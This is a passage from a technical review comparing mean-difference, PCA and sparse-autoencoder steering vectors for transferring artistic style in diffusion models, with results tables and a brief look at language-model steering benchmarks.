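LouvreSAE follows an SAE that Daujotas (2024) described in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*. Daujotas trained it on CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet images and used Kandinsky 2.2 to render the results. Only about 58,000 of its 163,840 features were ever active, including features for golden retrievers, pairs of things, image borders and some stylistic effects.

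The SAE explained 88 per cent of the variance in the embeddings. This figure is hard to compare with LouvreSAE's 73 per cent because the post doesn't give the number of features active per image, and an SAE can rebuild its input more accurately by using more features.

The missing 12 per cent mattered for appearance. Pictures drawn from rebuilt embeddings lost some of their aesthetic quality, so Daujotas saved what the SAE had failed to rebuild and added it back after each edit. If e is the original embedding, z its features, z′ the edited features and D the decoder, the edited embedding is

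e′ = D(z′) + (e − D(z))

The decoder is linear apart from a constant, which cancels, so e′ equals e plus the decoded change in the features. This is the same as adding a steering vector to the original embedding, as LouvreSAE also does. The autoencoder supplies the vector, but its reconstruction of the content image is not passed to the generator.

This fix protects the content image but doesn't help with the style set. If the dictionary has no feature for some quality of the paintings, the profile can't include that quality. An SAE trained on photographs probably lacks many such features, and Daujotas planned to train on more varied data to find more features for style and beauty.

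Daujotas previewed each feature by adding it to a standard picture at 7.5 times its highest observed strength. A human reviewer judged that 88 per cent of 200 randomly chosen previews clearly showed the feature's effect, and rated 63 per cent of a sample of automatic labels as good or great. Many CLIP features therefore have a visible effect on a generated picture, but these tests covered features of every kind, not just style.

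### How LouvreSAE scored

Panda and colleagues tested LouvreSAE on artists from ArtBench10, a collection of artworks from ten movements, and used ImageNet photographs as the content images. They compared it with three other methods for copying a style. B-LoRA trains one small adapter for the style and another for each content image, while InstantStyle and StyleShot each take one style image at a time. Panda and colleagues also ran their method with Daujotas's dictionary instead of their own.

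| Method | Generator | Gram loss, ×10⁻⁵ (lower is better) | CLIP style (higher) | VGG content loss (lower) | LPIPS (lower) | CLIP content (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-LoRA | SDXL | 16.3 | 0.21 | 42.53 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| InstantStyle | SDXL | 2.48 | 0.25 | 22.94 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| StyleShot | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.74 | 0.25 | 29.17 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Daujotas's dictionary | Kandinsky 2.2 | 2.18 | 0.21 | 37.32 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
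| LouvreSAE | Kandinsky 2.2 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 35.04 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

LouvreSAE had the best score on both measures of style, but InstantStyle stayed closer to the content image on two of the three measures of content. LouvreSAE took 6 seconds to build a profile from 40 images and 29 seconds to generate an image. B-LoRA took 660 and 30 seconds for the same steps. The other two methods needed no separate extraction but took 60 seconds or more per image. These times exclude training the SAE.

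The style result is weaker evidence than it looks. Lokesh and colleagues found almost no correlation between Gram loss and human ratings. The CLIP style score compares each result with the text "A painting in [Artist Name] signature style", so it depends on how well CLIP associates the artist's name with the style, and would be unreliable for an obscure painter. The methods also used different generators and different numbers of style pictures. No baseline used a mean difference or a principal component of the same embeddings, so the table doesn't show whether the sparse features were necessary.

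Part of LouvreSAE's measured content loss probably comes from the generator. Kandinsky's decoder receives only an embedding of the photograph, so it would change many details even without steering.

The comparison between the two dictionaries is better controlled because both used the same generator and recipe. LouvreSAE did better on every measure except CLIP content. Panda and colleagues add that Daujotas's dictionary tended to change the subject of a picture instead of its style, although its high CLIP content score suggests otherwise. LouvreSAE probably did better because it was trained on art, but the two SAEs also differ in size and training method.

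### Does the threshold remove the subject?

If recurrence separates style from subject, a stricter threshold should let less of the subject through. Panda and colleagues tried five values of P.

| P | Gram loss, ×10⁻⁵ | CLIP style | VGG content loss | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.55 | 0.280 | 35.77 | 0.722 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.273 | 35.85 | 0.775 |
| 0.6 | 1.73 | 0.270 | 35.04 | 0.730 |
| 0.7 | 2.02 | 0.253 | 36.43 | 0.780 |
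| 0.8 | 2.40 | 0.239 | 37.12 | 0.782 |

They settled on 0.6, although 0.4 scored better on three of the four measures. Raising P from 0.6 to 0.8 weakened the style and also moved the result further from the content image. The lack of a neutral set may explain this. The features that pass a very strict threshold may be those found in almost any painting, or any picture, and adding them at ten times their usual strength could distort the image without making it look more like the artist's work. The number of features kept also changes the vector's length, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of choosing different features.

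Panda and colleagues concede that style and subject remain correlated in the training data and that some content leaks into the profiles. They also note that a single profile can miss variety within an artist's work, and that adding a fixed vector may not suit every style.

LouvreSAE treats changes of layout as less of a problem. In its examples for the illustrator Arthur Rackham and the printmaker Hiroshige, the method changed the layout more than the baselines did, and the paper suggests that this may reflect the artist's style more fully. This follows from its definition of style, which includes recurring habits of composition. For a user who wants to keep a photograph's layout, such changes are content leakage.

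### Which block carries style

SAEs can also decompose the activations inside a generator. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) did this for SDXL Turbo in *One-Step is Enough*. They recorded the updates that four cross-attention blocks made to each position of the image while the model generated images for 1.5 million prompts. They then trained a separate SAE for each block, usually with 5,120 features.

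The block up.0.1, in the half of the U-Net that scales the image grid back up, appears to supply most of the colour and texture. When the researchers switched off its update, most colours and textures disappeared. Switching off down.2.1, an earlier block, changed the whole composition instead.

They then tested the blocks by moving features between pictures. They generated two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as style. For each feature, they subtracted its share of the total activation in the second picture from its share in the first. They added the features with the largest differences to the second picture and removed those with the most negative differences. For changes of style, colour, material and background, most of the selected features came from the up.0.1 block. For changes to objects and poses, most came from the up.0.0 block.

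Two smaller tests support this. In the first, Surkov and colleagues gave the model an empty prompt and switched on one feature at a time. The pictures from up.0.1 had an average CLIP similarity of 0.20 to the word "texture", compared with 0.18 for photographs of real textures and 0.13 for random pictures. In the second, the areas where up.0.1 features were active were modestly more uniform in colour than those for the other blocks.

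The up.0.1 block is therefore a sensible place to start when steering style in SDXL Turbo, although it was also the main source of features for changing the background. Its features worked best when applied to a chosen area, for example to add tiger stripes to a face. They were less effective when applied to the whole image, which is a concern for any method that adds the same style vector to every patch.

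Copying whole activations from one picture to the other, without any SAE, was a strong baseline. SAE features did better in eight of the nine kinds of edit, producing more of the intended change for the same amount of disturbance to the picture. Moving more features at normal strength brought the results closer to the baseline, as expected, because all the features together roughly rebuild the activation.

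The features also worked in the ordinary version of SDXL, which takes many steps and uses classifier-free guidance. Surkov and colleagues added each feature in the prompted run and subtracted it in the unprompted run. If the two predictions change by Δ and −Δ, the final prediction changes by (2w − 1)Δ, where w is the guidance scale. At a scale of 4.5, that is 8Δ, compared with 4.5Δ for steering only the prompted run.

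### Which steps carry style

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi studied when steering works best during denoising. They trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of denoising in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older U-Net model, and steered the U-Net's bottleneck during each stage.

To control layout, they strengthened an object's features in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere, then checked where the object appeared. To change style, they added one feature at every position, using features for cartoons, paintings and beach scenes. They counted a style edit as successful if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to words associated with the feature. The style figures are averages over the three features, with 1,000 prompts for each.

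| Stage steered | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Steering in the early stage rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style. In the middle stage, when the layout was mostly settled, the same kind of steering made pictures look like cartoons or paintings while the objects stayed in place. Steering in the final stage changed only small textures. Wang's team also found that steering works better in the later steps. The early-stage results match the labrador example, in which the dog's posture changed when the anime vector was applied from the start.

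The success rate is a lenient measure because any rise in similarity counts as a success. Chance would put the object in the right quarter 25 per cent of the time, but Tinaz and colleagues didn't test random directions, so there is no comparable baseline for style. At the middle stage, the beach feature had the highest success rate, at 96 per cent, but it is closer to subject matter than to style. The painting feature reached 88 per cent.

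The stages also used different features. The researchers chose the three features by looking at pictures from the middle stage, then looked for matching features at the other stages by comparing word embeddings of the objects associated with each feature. Object names are a poor guide to style, so the early and final features may have been worse matches. This could account for part of the middle stage's advantage, but it wouldn't explain why layout was so much easier to change at the early stage.

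Neither study steered the best block during the best steps. Tinaz and colleagues steered the bottleneck, where Surkov and colleagues found that features had little effect. Tinaz and colleagues, like Wang's team, suspect that skip connections bypassed their edits. Steering up.0.1 in the middle steps would be a sensible first experiment. In examples from ordinary SDXL, features from up.0.1 took effect later than features from down.2.1.

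### When a style feature does nothing

Adding a feature that responds to a style may not produce that style. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Flux.1 and found a feature that was active in anime pictures. Adding it changed the result for the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect on the result for "A person". They suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have already produced something related to it.

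This is one example, but it matters for anyone with a folder of paintings, because they usually want to apply the style to unrelated subjects. It is also another reason to test a style vector on plain prompts.

Shabalin and colleagues steered only the first five of seven steps, because steering all seven caused visible artefacts. They worked mostly at the last of the 19 blocks with separate text and image streams.

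Their training problems also matter for PCA. At first, more than 99 per cent of the features were dead, because a few dozen directions held most of the variance in the activations and the SAE used its features to represent those. The researchers don't know what these directions represent, but suggest the image's noise level, the position of each patch or information from CLIP. Whitening the data, which means rotating it onto its principal components and dividing each one by its standard deviation, reduced the share of dead features to below 30 per cent. PCA on raw activations from this part of Flux.1 could find the same directions, and the first component might then describe noise or position rather than the paintings' style or subjects.

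### One feature or many

A painter's style probably needs several features, although single features are convenient for experiments. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced how features in Flux.1 feed into one another and broke an artistic style down into simpler visual and verbal parts. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single dictionary for the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied, covering all 50 denoising steps of SDXL. They found that concept-related activity moves from the early block, down.2.1, towards the later ones as denoising proceeds, and they describe the dictionary's representations of style as distributed. Both papers support using a profile of many features, as in LouvreSAE, over a single "watercolour" feature.

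Lei and Yao's method for selecting features could also fix the weakness in LouvreSAE's method. They find the features for a concept by comparing matched prompts with and without it, using nearly the same difference in shares as Surkov and colleagues. Before choosing the top ten, they discard any feature that is active more than 90 per cent of the time in that block on ordinary prompts. A user with only a folder of paintings has no matched prompts, but could still encode a neutral set of images and discard the features that are common there too.

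None of these studies built a profile from real paintings inside a generator. One could try this by adding noise to the canvases, as Wang's team did with photographs, and encoding the update of a block such as up.0.1 at every patch. The recurrence rule would need adjusting, because a feature could be active on one patch of a canvas or on all of them. Requiring a feature to cover a minimum area of each canvas would help exclude features for small objects, but those for a painter's skies and fields could still pass.

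## Principal components and sparse autoencoders compared

An SAE and a mean difference look like quite different ways to get a style vector, but simple algebra connects them. An SAE writes the activation x of a picture as

x = b + Wz + r

Here b is a constant that the decoder always adds, each column of W is the direction of one feature, z lists the feature strengths for that picture, and r is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Averaging both sides over the style set gives

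x̄ = b + W z̄ + r̄

where a bar marks an average. The term W z̄ is the vector that results from keeping every feature and averaging its strength over all the pictures. It equals the set's average activation minus a constant and minus the average reconstruction error. Writing the same equation for a neutral set and subtracting it removes the constant:

W(z̄_S − z̄_N) = (x̄_S − x̄_N) − (r̄_S − r̄_N)

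S is the style set and N is the neutral set. The first bracket on the right-hand side is the mean difference. An SAE that keeps all its features therefore returns the mean difference minus whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. It can improve on the mean difference only by dropping or reweighting features.

### What dropping features changes

Suppose each of forty paintings activates 32 features on average, as in LouvreSAE. Every active feature has strength 1, and the feature directions are at right angles to each other. Ten features are active in every painting, and four garden features are each active in half of them. The other 400 features are for particular subjects, and each is active in two paintings.

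The shared features keep their strength of 1 in the average, while the garden features fall to 0.5 and the particular subjects to 0.05. The squared lengths of the three parts are 10, 1 and 1, so the average has a cosine of √(10/12), or about 0.91, with the shared part. A threshold of 60 per cent removes the garden features and the particular subjects, which raises the cosine to 1. The gain is modest because averaging has already shrunk the rare subjects, and it would be larger with fewer paintings.

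A neutral set cancels the garden features if half of its pictures show gardens too. It also cancels features that are active in almost any picture.

LouvreSAE's recipe differs from the algebra in one respect, because it averages a feature's strength only over the pictures where the feature is active. Without a threshold, this would greatly exaggerate rare subjects. In the earlier example with four paintings, brushwork averages 2 either way, but faces average 1.5 over all four pictures and 6 over the one portrait, so that portrait would dominate the vector. With the threshold at 0.6, the exaggeration is at most a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

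A profile can't include a quality that the dictionary lacks. The mean difference keeps that quality because it includes the difference in average errors. Adding the difference in average errors back to the SAE vector would restore the quality, but it would also restore any subject matter the dictionary missed.

### Using an SAE to read a principal component

Centred PCA has no similar relation to the mean difference. The table lists the other differences between the two decompositions, with forty paintings and LouvreSAE's dictionary as examples.

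| | Centred PCA of the style set | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | None beyond the forty paintings | About 5 million other images |
| Number of directions | At most 39 | 20,480 |
| Angles between directions | Always right angles | Any |
| Directions used per picture | Usually all of them | About 32 |
| Order | By variance within the set | None |
| Sign | Arbitrary | Fixed, since strengths are never negative |
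| Labels | None | One per feature, of varying quality |

The labels are useful even to someone who steers with PCA, because an SAE can describe what a principal component contains. Let w be the component and p = w·x the position of a picture along it. Substituting the SAE's equation for x and taking the covariance of both sides with p gives

variance of p = Σ_j (w·d_j) cov(z_j, p) + cov(w·r, p)

where d_j is the direction of feature j. Each term in the sum is the part of the component's variance that one feature accounts for, and the last term is the part that the dictionary can't explain. Individual terms can be negative when features overlap.

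For the four paintings, with the five feature directions at right angles and no reconstruction error, faces account for 78 per cent of the first component's variance, boats for 12 per cent, greenery for 7 per cent and brushwork for about 0.1 per cent. These shares show that the component represents subject matter, so a reader could remove it from the mean difference, as suggested earlier.

The SAE's encoder is poorly suited to taking a component directly as input, because it was trained on activations of whole pictures, and a component is a difference between pictures, scaled to an arbitrary length of one. Feature strengths also can't be negative, so the encoder would miss features that are weaker at the component's positive end.

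SAE features can be used to interpret the mean difference m in the same way. Feature j accounts for a fraction (m·d_j)(z̄_Sj − z̄_Nj)/|m|² of the squared length of m. A user can therefore label the mean difference with SAE features without steering by them.

### PCA and an SAE on the same gradients

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, applied both methods to the same data from an image generator. They wanted to find the variations that a model can produce for one concept, such as "dog", so they looked for changes to the word's embedding that would turn one dog into another:

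1. Generate 10,000 pictures from a prompt such as "A picture of a dog".
2. Take two of them, add noise to the first, and have the model estimate the finished picture.
3. Measure the squared difference between this estimate and the second picture.
4. Compute the gradient of that error with respect to the embedding of "dog". Moving the embedding against the gradient moves the estimate towards the second picture.

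They repeated steps 2 to 4 until they had 10,000 gradients for each concept, then looked for directions with PCA and a sparse autoencoder (SAE). To steer, they added a direction to the word's embedding, which has 2,048 numbers in SDXL.

The PCA keeps components with more than 2.5 times the average variance, which leaves 65 to 95 per concept. The SAE has 2,048 features, no more than the number of embedding dimensions, and 1,425 to 1,880 of them are ever active. Larger dictionaries brought limited benefits. A 32-fold increase in size gave only about six times as many active features.

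To check that the gradients contain the right information, Skierś and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on coloured shapes. Squares varied only in colour, triangles in colour and size, and circles in colour, size and position, so the correct spaces had three, four and six dimensions. They estimated the number of dimensions with a separate method and kept that many principal components. The components covered 96 per cent of the correct space for squares, 94 per cent for triangles and 97 per cent for circles. Three random directions would cover about 5 per cent of the space for squares, because the model's embedding has 64 dimensions.

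For circles, the estimate was eight dimensions instead of six. The two extra directions changed the picture six to nine times as much as random directions did, so the model had probably learned to respond to them even though the data did not require this.

This test covered PCA but not the SAE. It also measures whether the components together span the right space, not whether each one matches a single attribute, which matters more for steering with one direction. Components that each mix size with redness could score as well as components that separate the two.

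The larger experiments compare the two methods directly. The researchers used SDXL-DMD, a fast version of SDXL, and added three random directions at a time to restore the variety that fast models lose. They compared the results with 10,000 pictures from ordinary SDXL. In the table, precision measures the share of steered pictures that fall within the range of ordinary SDXL's pictures, and recall measures how much of that range the steered pictures cover.

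| Concept | FID, PCA (lower is better) | FID, SAE | Precision, PCA | Precision, SAE | Recall, PCA | Recall, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 26.57 | 26.35 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Cat | 23.60 | 19.94 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Dog | 32.95 | 25.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Monster | 107.46 | 99.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Person | 47.35 | 38.90 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

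The SAE had a better FID than PCA for every concept, although the difference was negligible for cars. PCA covered more of SDXL's range for four of the five concepts but produced more pictures outside it. For monsters, steering with PCA gave a worse FID than the unsteered fast model's 103.95.

Skierś and colleagues explain this by how the SAE's features are distributed. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so common kinds of variation get more features, and randomly chosen features tend to reflect them. PCA gives each kind of variation one component, and the test picks minor components as often as major ones, so PCA's disadvantage comes partly from the test. Making step sizes proportional to each component's standard deviation would be a fairer use of PCA.

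The SAE directions also seem to have caused less unintended change. A vision-language model rated 300 pairs of pictures for each method on a scale from 1 to 5. The change in the intended attribute averaged 4.76 for PCA and 4.79 for the SAE. Unintended changes in composition averaged 1.89 for PCA and 1.62 for the SAE, and unintended changes in style averaged 1.84 and 1.52. Part of this gap may be because the PCA directions had a stronger effect overall. At the highest strength tested on monsters, they produced slightly more varied pictures than the SAE directions and matched the prompt slightly less well.

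The results suggest that SAE directions are somewhat cleaner for varying a concept. They don't show which method would better isolate a painter's style, because the concepts tested were of many kinds and the measures were mostly of variety. If every picture in the procedure were a Monet, the gradients would describe how to turn one Monet into another. Finding Monet's style would require pairs in which the first picture is neutral and the second is a Monet. The average gradient would then contain the style, but centring would remove it by subtracting that average.

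### A single feature against a dense difference

D-Scope, which Xu and colleagues released in September 2026, allows a comparison between a single SAE feature and a difference of activations. A user types a description such as "red dress", and the system finds one feature to produce it. For every feature, the researchers collect in advance the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture. They embed these patches with SigLIP 2, an encoder similar to CLIP, and average the embeddings. The system then picks the feature whose average is closest to the embedding of the text.

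A search for "red dress" may match a feature for dresses instead of redness. A second version of the search avoids this by first subtracting the text embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress". This applies the mean-difference idea to two phrases.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 cases in three generators. The cases involved changes to colour, material, pattern, appearance and shape, and the system added the feature's direction only to the patches showing the object. The researchers used SigLIP 2 to measure how much closer the object came to the description. One reference method generates a new picture from a prompt that names the change. The other, "Oracle Dense", also runs that prompt, averages the activations over the object, and subtracts the corresponding average for the original picture. It then steers with the result, which is a mean difference from a single matched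 pair.

The dense difference outperformed the single feature in all three generators. With the better search method and the best of 15 dictionaries, the single feature achieved 86, 78 and 86 per cent of the dense difference's gain. The averages across the dictionaries were 79, 69 and 82 per cent. In two of the generators, the feature from the best-scoring dictionary also changed the rest of the picture more than the dense difference did.

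The comparison gives each side a different advantage. The dense difference uses activations from a picture that already shows the change, which D-Scope is not given. SigLIP 2 was used to choose the feature and the best steering strength for each case, and also to compute the final score, which probably favours the features found with it. The benchmark does not test principal components, and its changes are local, such as a striped shirt, so the percentages may not apply to a style that covers the whole picture.

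One of the 150 SAEs in this work explained 99.97 per cent of the variance in an early layer while using only 1.5 per cent of its features. In every matched comparison, initialising b to the mean or geometric median of the activations increased the share of features in use. For two of the three SAE types, it also improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. Centring removes the style from PCA, but in an SAE it only means the features don't have to represent what all activations have in common.

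### Steering by asking about activations

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (November 2026), Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu trained a language model to answer questions about a picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium while it is still generating that picture. They trained it on about 2.5 million questions and answers on 500,000 pictures. This method needs neither principal components nor sparse autoencoder features.

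The same model can then steer the generator. Yamamoto and colleagues ask the model "What medium is the image made in?" and train a LoRA adapter on the generator until the model's answer from the activations at step 6 of 28 is "Pencil" instead of "Photography". A second objective keeps the answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to the original answers.

They compared this with two baselines. One uses the same training but replaces the activation reader with a vision-language model applied to the half-finished picture. The other is Concept Sliders, which trains an adapter from a pair of phrases. To make the comparison fair, they limited how much each method could change the picture on average, as measured by DreamSim, a perceptual distance. The table gives, for the tightest and loosest limits, the percentage of pictures that a separate AI model judged to be in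 the target style.

| Style | Vision-language model, 0.3 | Concept Sliders, 0.3 | Activation reader, 0.3 | Vision-language model, 0.5 | Concept Sliders, 0.5 | Activation reader, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watercolour | 28 | 19 | 84 | 41 | 100 | 97 |
| Ink drawing | 0 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 59 | 88 |
| Anime | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 69 | 78 |
| Pencil sketch | 0 | 0 | 22 | 3 | 88 | 97 |

Reading activations appears to help most when the picture must stay close to the original. Each percentage is based on only 32 prompts, which the researchers also used to choose the steering strengths. All four styles have common names, which the method depends on, so it wouldn't directly help with an obscure painter.

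The study doesn't test a mean difference, a principal component or an SAE feature, and an adapter can make changes that no fixed vector can. Its protocol would still suit comparing those three kinds of vector, because the results depend heavily on the limit. At a limit of 0.5, Concept Sliders looks almost as good as the activation reader on most of these styles, while at 0.3 it fails completely on three of them.

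Yamamoto and colleagues also used the reader to find the parts of the generator that determine the medium. They scored 1,375 attention heads and other components, then replaced the outputs of the 16 highest-scoring ones with outputs from a picture in another medium. This changed the medium in 88 per cent of 16 test pairs, compared with 31 per cent when they replaced random components. Such a search could narrow down where to apply a style vector.

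### Benchmarks on language models

The most direct comparisons of mean, PCA and SAE vectors come from language models. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 72 texts that expressed it and 72 that didn't. A method had to detect the concept in new texts and get the model to include it in its answers. An AI judge scored each answer on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. Failure on any one of these sharply lowered the combined score.

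Their PCA subtracts the average of the 72 positive texts and takes the first component. This is centred PCA of the style set, but with texts instead of paintings.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection accuracy | 0.917 | 0.157 |
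| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoRA adapter | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

PCA did worst of the three types of vector on both tasks, as the simple model predicts, and adding the negative texts to the PCA made no significant difference. The mean difference also beat the SAE, even though the concepts came from the SAE's list of labels. Asking the model to mention the concept worked far better than all three, but this isn't possible for a style that has no name.

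Im and Li tested their theorem on seven behaviours, including refusing requests and accepting correction, in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. They used pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the behaviour and one not, to compare the mean of the differences with two forms of PCA and a classifier. They applied all the vectors to the same layer and chose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for each.

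On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference worked best for all seven behaviours. It gave the desired answer an average probability of 71 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for both PCA of the differences and PCA of the pooled activations, and 56 per cent for the classifier. Subtracting the mean-difference vectors to suppress the behaviours lowered the probability to 23 per cent, compared with 42 and 45 per cent for the two forms of PCA.

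The gap may overstate PCA's weakness, because their principal components had length one while the mean difference kept its natural length. With a multiplier of at most 3, the PCA vectors may have been too short. Direction was also a problem. When Im and Li plotted the activations for accepting correction, the two kinds of answer differed in a direction nearly at right angles to the PCA vector. Even when Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each method and concept, PCA scored less than half as much as the mean difference.

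The mean difference did less well on open-ended questions. It had the largest effect for four behaviours and the classifier for the other three, so PCA never had the largest. For accepting correction, the classifier's effect was more than three times as large as the mean difference's.

Adding the mean difference also did harm on questions that the model already tended to answer as desired. It lowered the probability of the desired answer for all seven behaviours, by 27 percentage points on average. The vector moves a typical negative example to a typical positive one, so it moves an already positive example past that point. A painter's style vector may similarly overshoot when the prompt already asks for an oil painting.

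### Replies in defence of SAEs

In Wu and colleagues' table, choosing the SAE feature that best detects a concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering at all, which points to a weakness in how they used SAEs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, they argue that a feature that responds to a concept in the input may not produce that concept in the output, and that choosing features by their effect on the output can improve steering. The anime feature in Flux.1 that had no effect on "A person" looks like an example of this mismatch in an image model.

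Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, based a method for choosing features on this idea. They took posts from question-and-answer forums that users had tagged by topic, and measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag. They discarded features with little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. With these features, SAE steering came close to the LoRA result on the same benchmark but trailed prompting.

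This shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE can supply a good vector for any given concept, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found good features. Wu and colleagues fixed their list of concepts first. A user with forty paintings is in the same situation as Wu and colleagues, since the style is given and the SAE's dictionary may not contain it.

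The replies still suggest an improvement to LouvreSAE's recipe, which chooses features by how often they respond to the paintings. One could add each chosen feature to a few plain pictures and drop the features that have no visible effect or introduce objects. The sphere pictures that Panda and colleagues made for labelling already provide part of this check.

### How far the text results apply to pictures

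Centring works the same way on any activations, so PCA should also do poorly on a style set that contains only positive examples, though the size of the gap may differ. Wu and colleagues applied PCA to the activations of individual tokens, so the first component may partly reflect differences between words. Averaging over patches, or using CLIP embeddings, avoids the corresponding problem with paintings.

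The ranking of SAEs below the mean difference is less likely to carry over unchanged. Wu and colleagues steered with one feature per concept, chosen using AI-written labels, and they suggest that shallow labels partly explain the poor result. LouvreSAE uses many features and chooses them from the paintings. By the algebra above, adding more features brings an SAE vector closer to the mean, so a full profile should behave more like the mean difference than a single feature does.

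The tasks also differ. In the text benchmark, a model mostly has to mention a subject, which it can do in one sentence, while a style has to affect every part of a picture without changing what the picture shows. Style is also harder to judge, because people often disagree about it, whereas a judge can easily tell whether a text mentions a bridge.

None of these studies compares a mean difference, a principal component and an SAE profile using the same test and the same artworks. LouvreSAE's setup would make this comparison possible with little work, because all three vectors can be computed from the same forty CLIP embeddings, Kandinsky can generate the images, and only the SAE needs training. The controls described earlier would apply. Measuring the cosine between the SAE vector and the mean difference first would also help, because if it is close to 1, the two will produce nearly the same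 images and the SAE's remaining advantage will be its labels.

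## Where a single direction falls short

A steering vector applies the same shift to every picture, whether the vector comes from a mean difference, a principal component or an SAE profile. This could fall short because the change that produces a style may depend on the subject, some parts of a style may not be shifts at all, and the remaining parts may need more than one direction.

### Does the shift depend on the subject?

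In *StyleComposer*, Lee, Kang and Ahn (2026) tested this in CLIP space. They generated five scenes with Flux.1: a lighthouse, a cat by a window, a mountain village, a vase of flowers and a sailing ship. They changed the colours by applying 23 hue rotations, spaced 15 degrees apart, to each finished picture. To change the texture, they regenerated each scene from the same seed with 12 style phrases, such as mosaic, embroidery and ukiyo-e.

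For every edit, the original picture's CLIP embedding was subtracted from the edited picture's, and the difference was scaled to length one. Averaging these differences gave each scene one colour direction and one texture direction. If a type of edit moved every scene the same way, its directions for any two scenes would have a cosine similarity of 1.

| Edit | Average cosine between scenes | Range over the ten pairs | Range of the average when one scene is left out |
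|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.46 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Texture | 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.58 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the shift depends heavily on the scene, and their own method avoids CLIP embeddings for this reason.

The colour figure is hard to interpret because the scenes started with different palettes. Suppose CLIP arranged hues around a circle, in the same plane for every subject. If a scene were edited to hues all around the circle, the average edit would point from its starting hue towards the opposite one. A red scene and a teal one would then have opposite average directions, and two scenes a quarter-turn apart would have a cosine of zero, even though the arrangement of hues didn't depend on the subject.

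The texture test avoids this problem, since every scene started as a photograph. But each direction averages 12 styles, so it mostly represents the change from a photograph to something else. The cosine for mosaic alone could be higher or lower. Regenerating a scene can also alter its content slightly, which would lower the cosine. The test uses only five scenes and one of the smaller CLIP models, and it doesn't cover the generator's inner layers.

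Even a cosine of 0.37 leaves room for a useful vector. Suppose each scene's direction has a part common to all scenes and a part of its own, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. The common part then makes up 37 per cent of the squared length. A vector taken from one scene has a cosine of 0.37 with the shift that a new scene needs. Averaging over n scenes shrinks the individual parts, and the cosine becomes

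κ / √(κ + (1 − κ)/n)

where κ is 0.37. With 40 scenes this is 0.60, close to the limit of 0.61. Varied subjects therefore improve the vector a good deal, which fits the PixArt result in which a vector for surprise made from prompts about people also worked on a cat. The remaining 63 per cent of the squared length depends on the subject, and no fixed vector can supply it.

### What a uniform shift leaves out

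Style includes colour, brushwork and habits of composition, and a generator may represent these in different ways. Lee and colleagues first looked for these differences in the latent of Flux.1's autoencoder, which has 16 numbers at each position. Like Pach's team, they used PCA on solid-colour pictures to find three colour dimensions. They then measured how much of the change from various edits fell within those three dimensions. To do this, they compared the spread of values before and after each edit, ignoring their positions in the picture.

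The three dimensions held 93.0 per cent of the change from colour edits, 55.6 per cent from texture edits and 38.6 per cent from layout edits, such as flips and zooms. An even spread over all 16 dimensions would put 18.75 per cent there. So three dimensions are nearly enough for colour but not for texture. Because the researchers chose these dimensions for colour, the test doesn't show how many dimensions texture needs. The "colour" dimensions are also not purely about colour, since over half of the texture change fell in them even after the researchers had matched the palettes.

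Their second test concerned attention. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every position. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the second position's value the first receives. The researchers ran a reference picture through Flux.1 alongside the picture being generated, and let the new picture attend to the reference's keys and values as well as its own. They repeated this with nine references, five prompts and two seeds, and measured how far the new picture moved toward the reference, as a fraction of the distance between them.

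| What the new picture received | Colour | Texture | Structure | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.243 |
| The reference's keys and values | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.202 |
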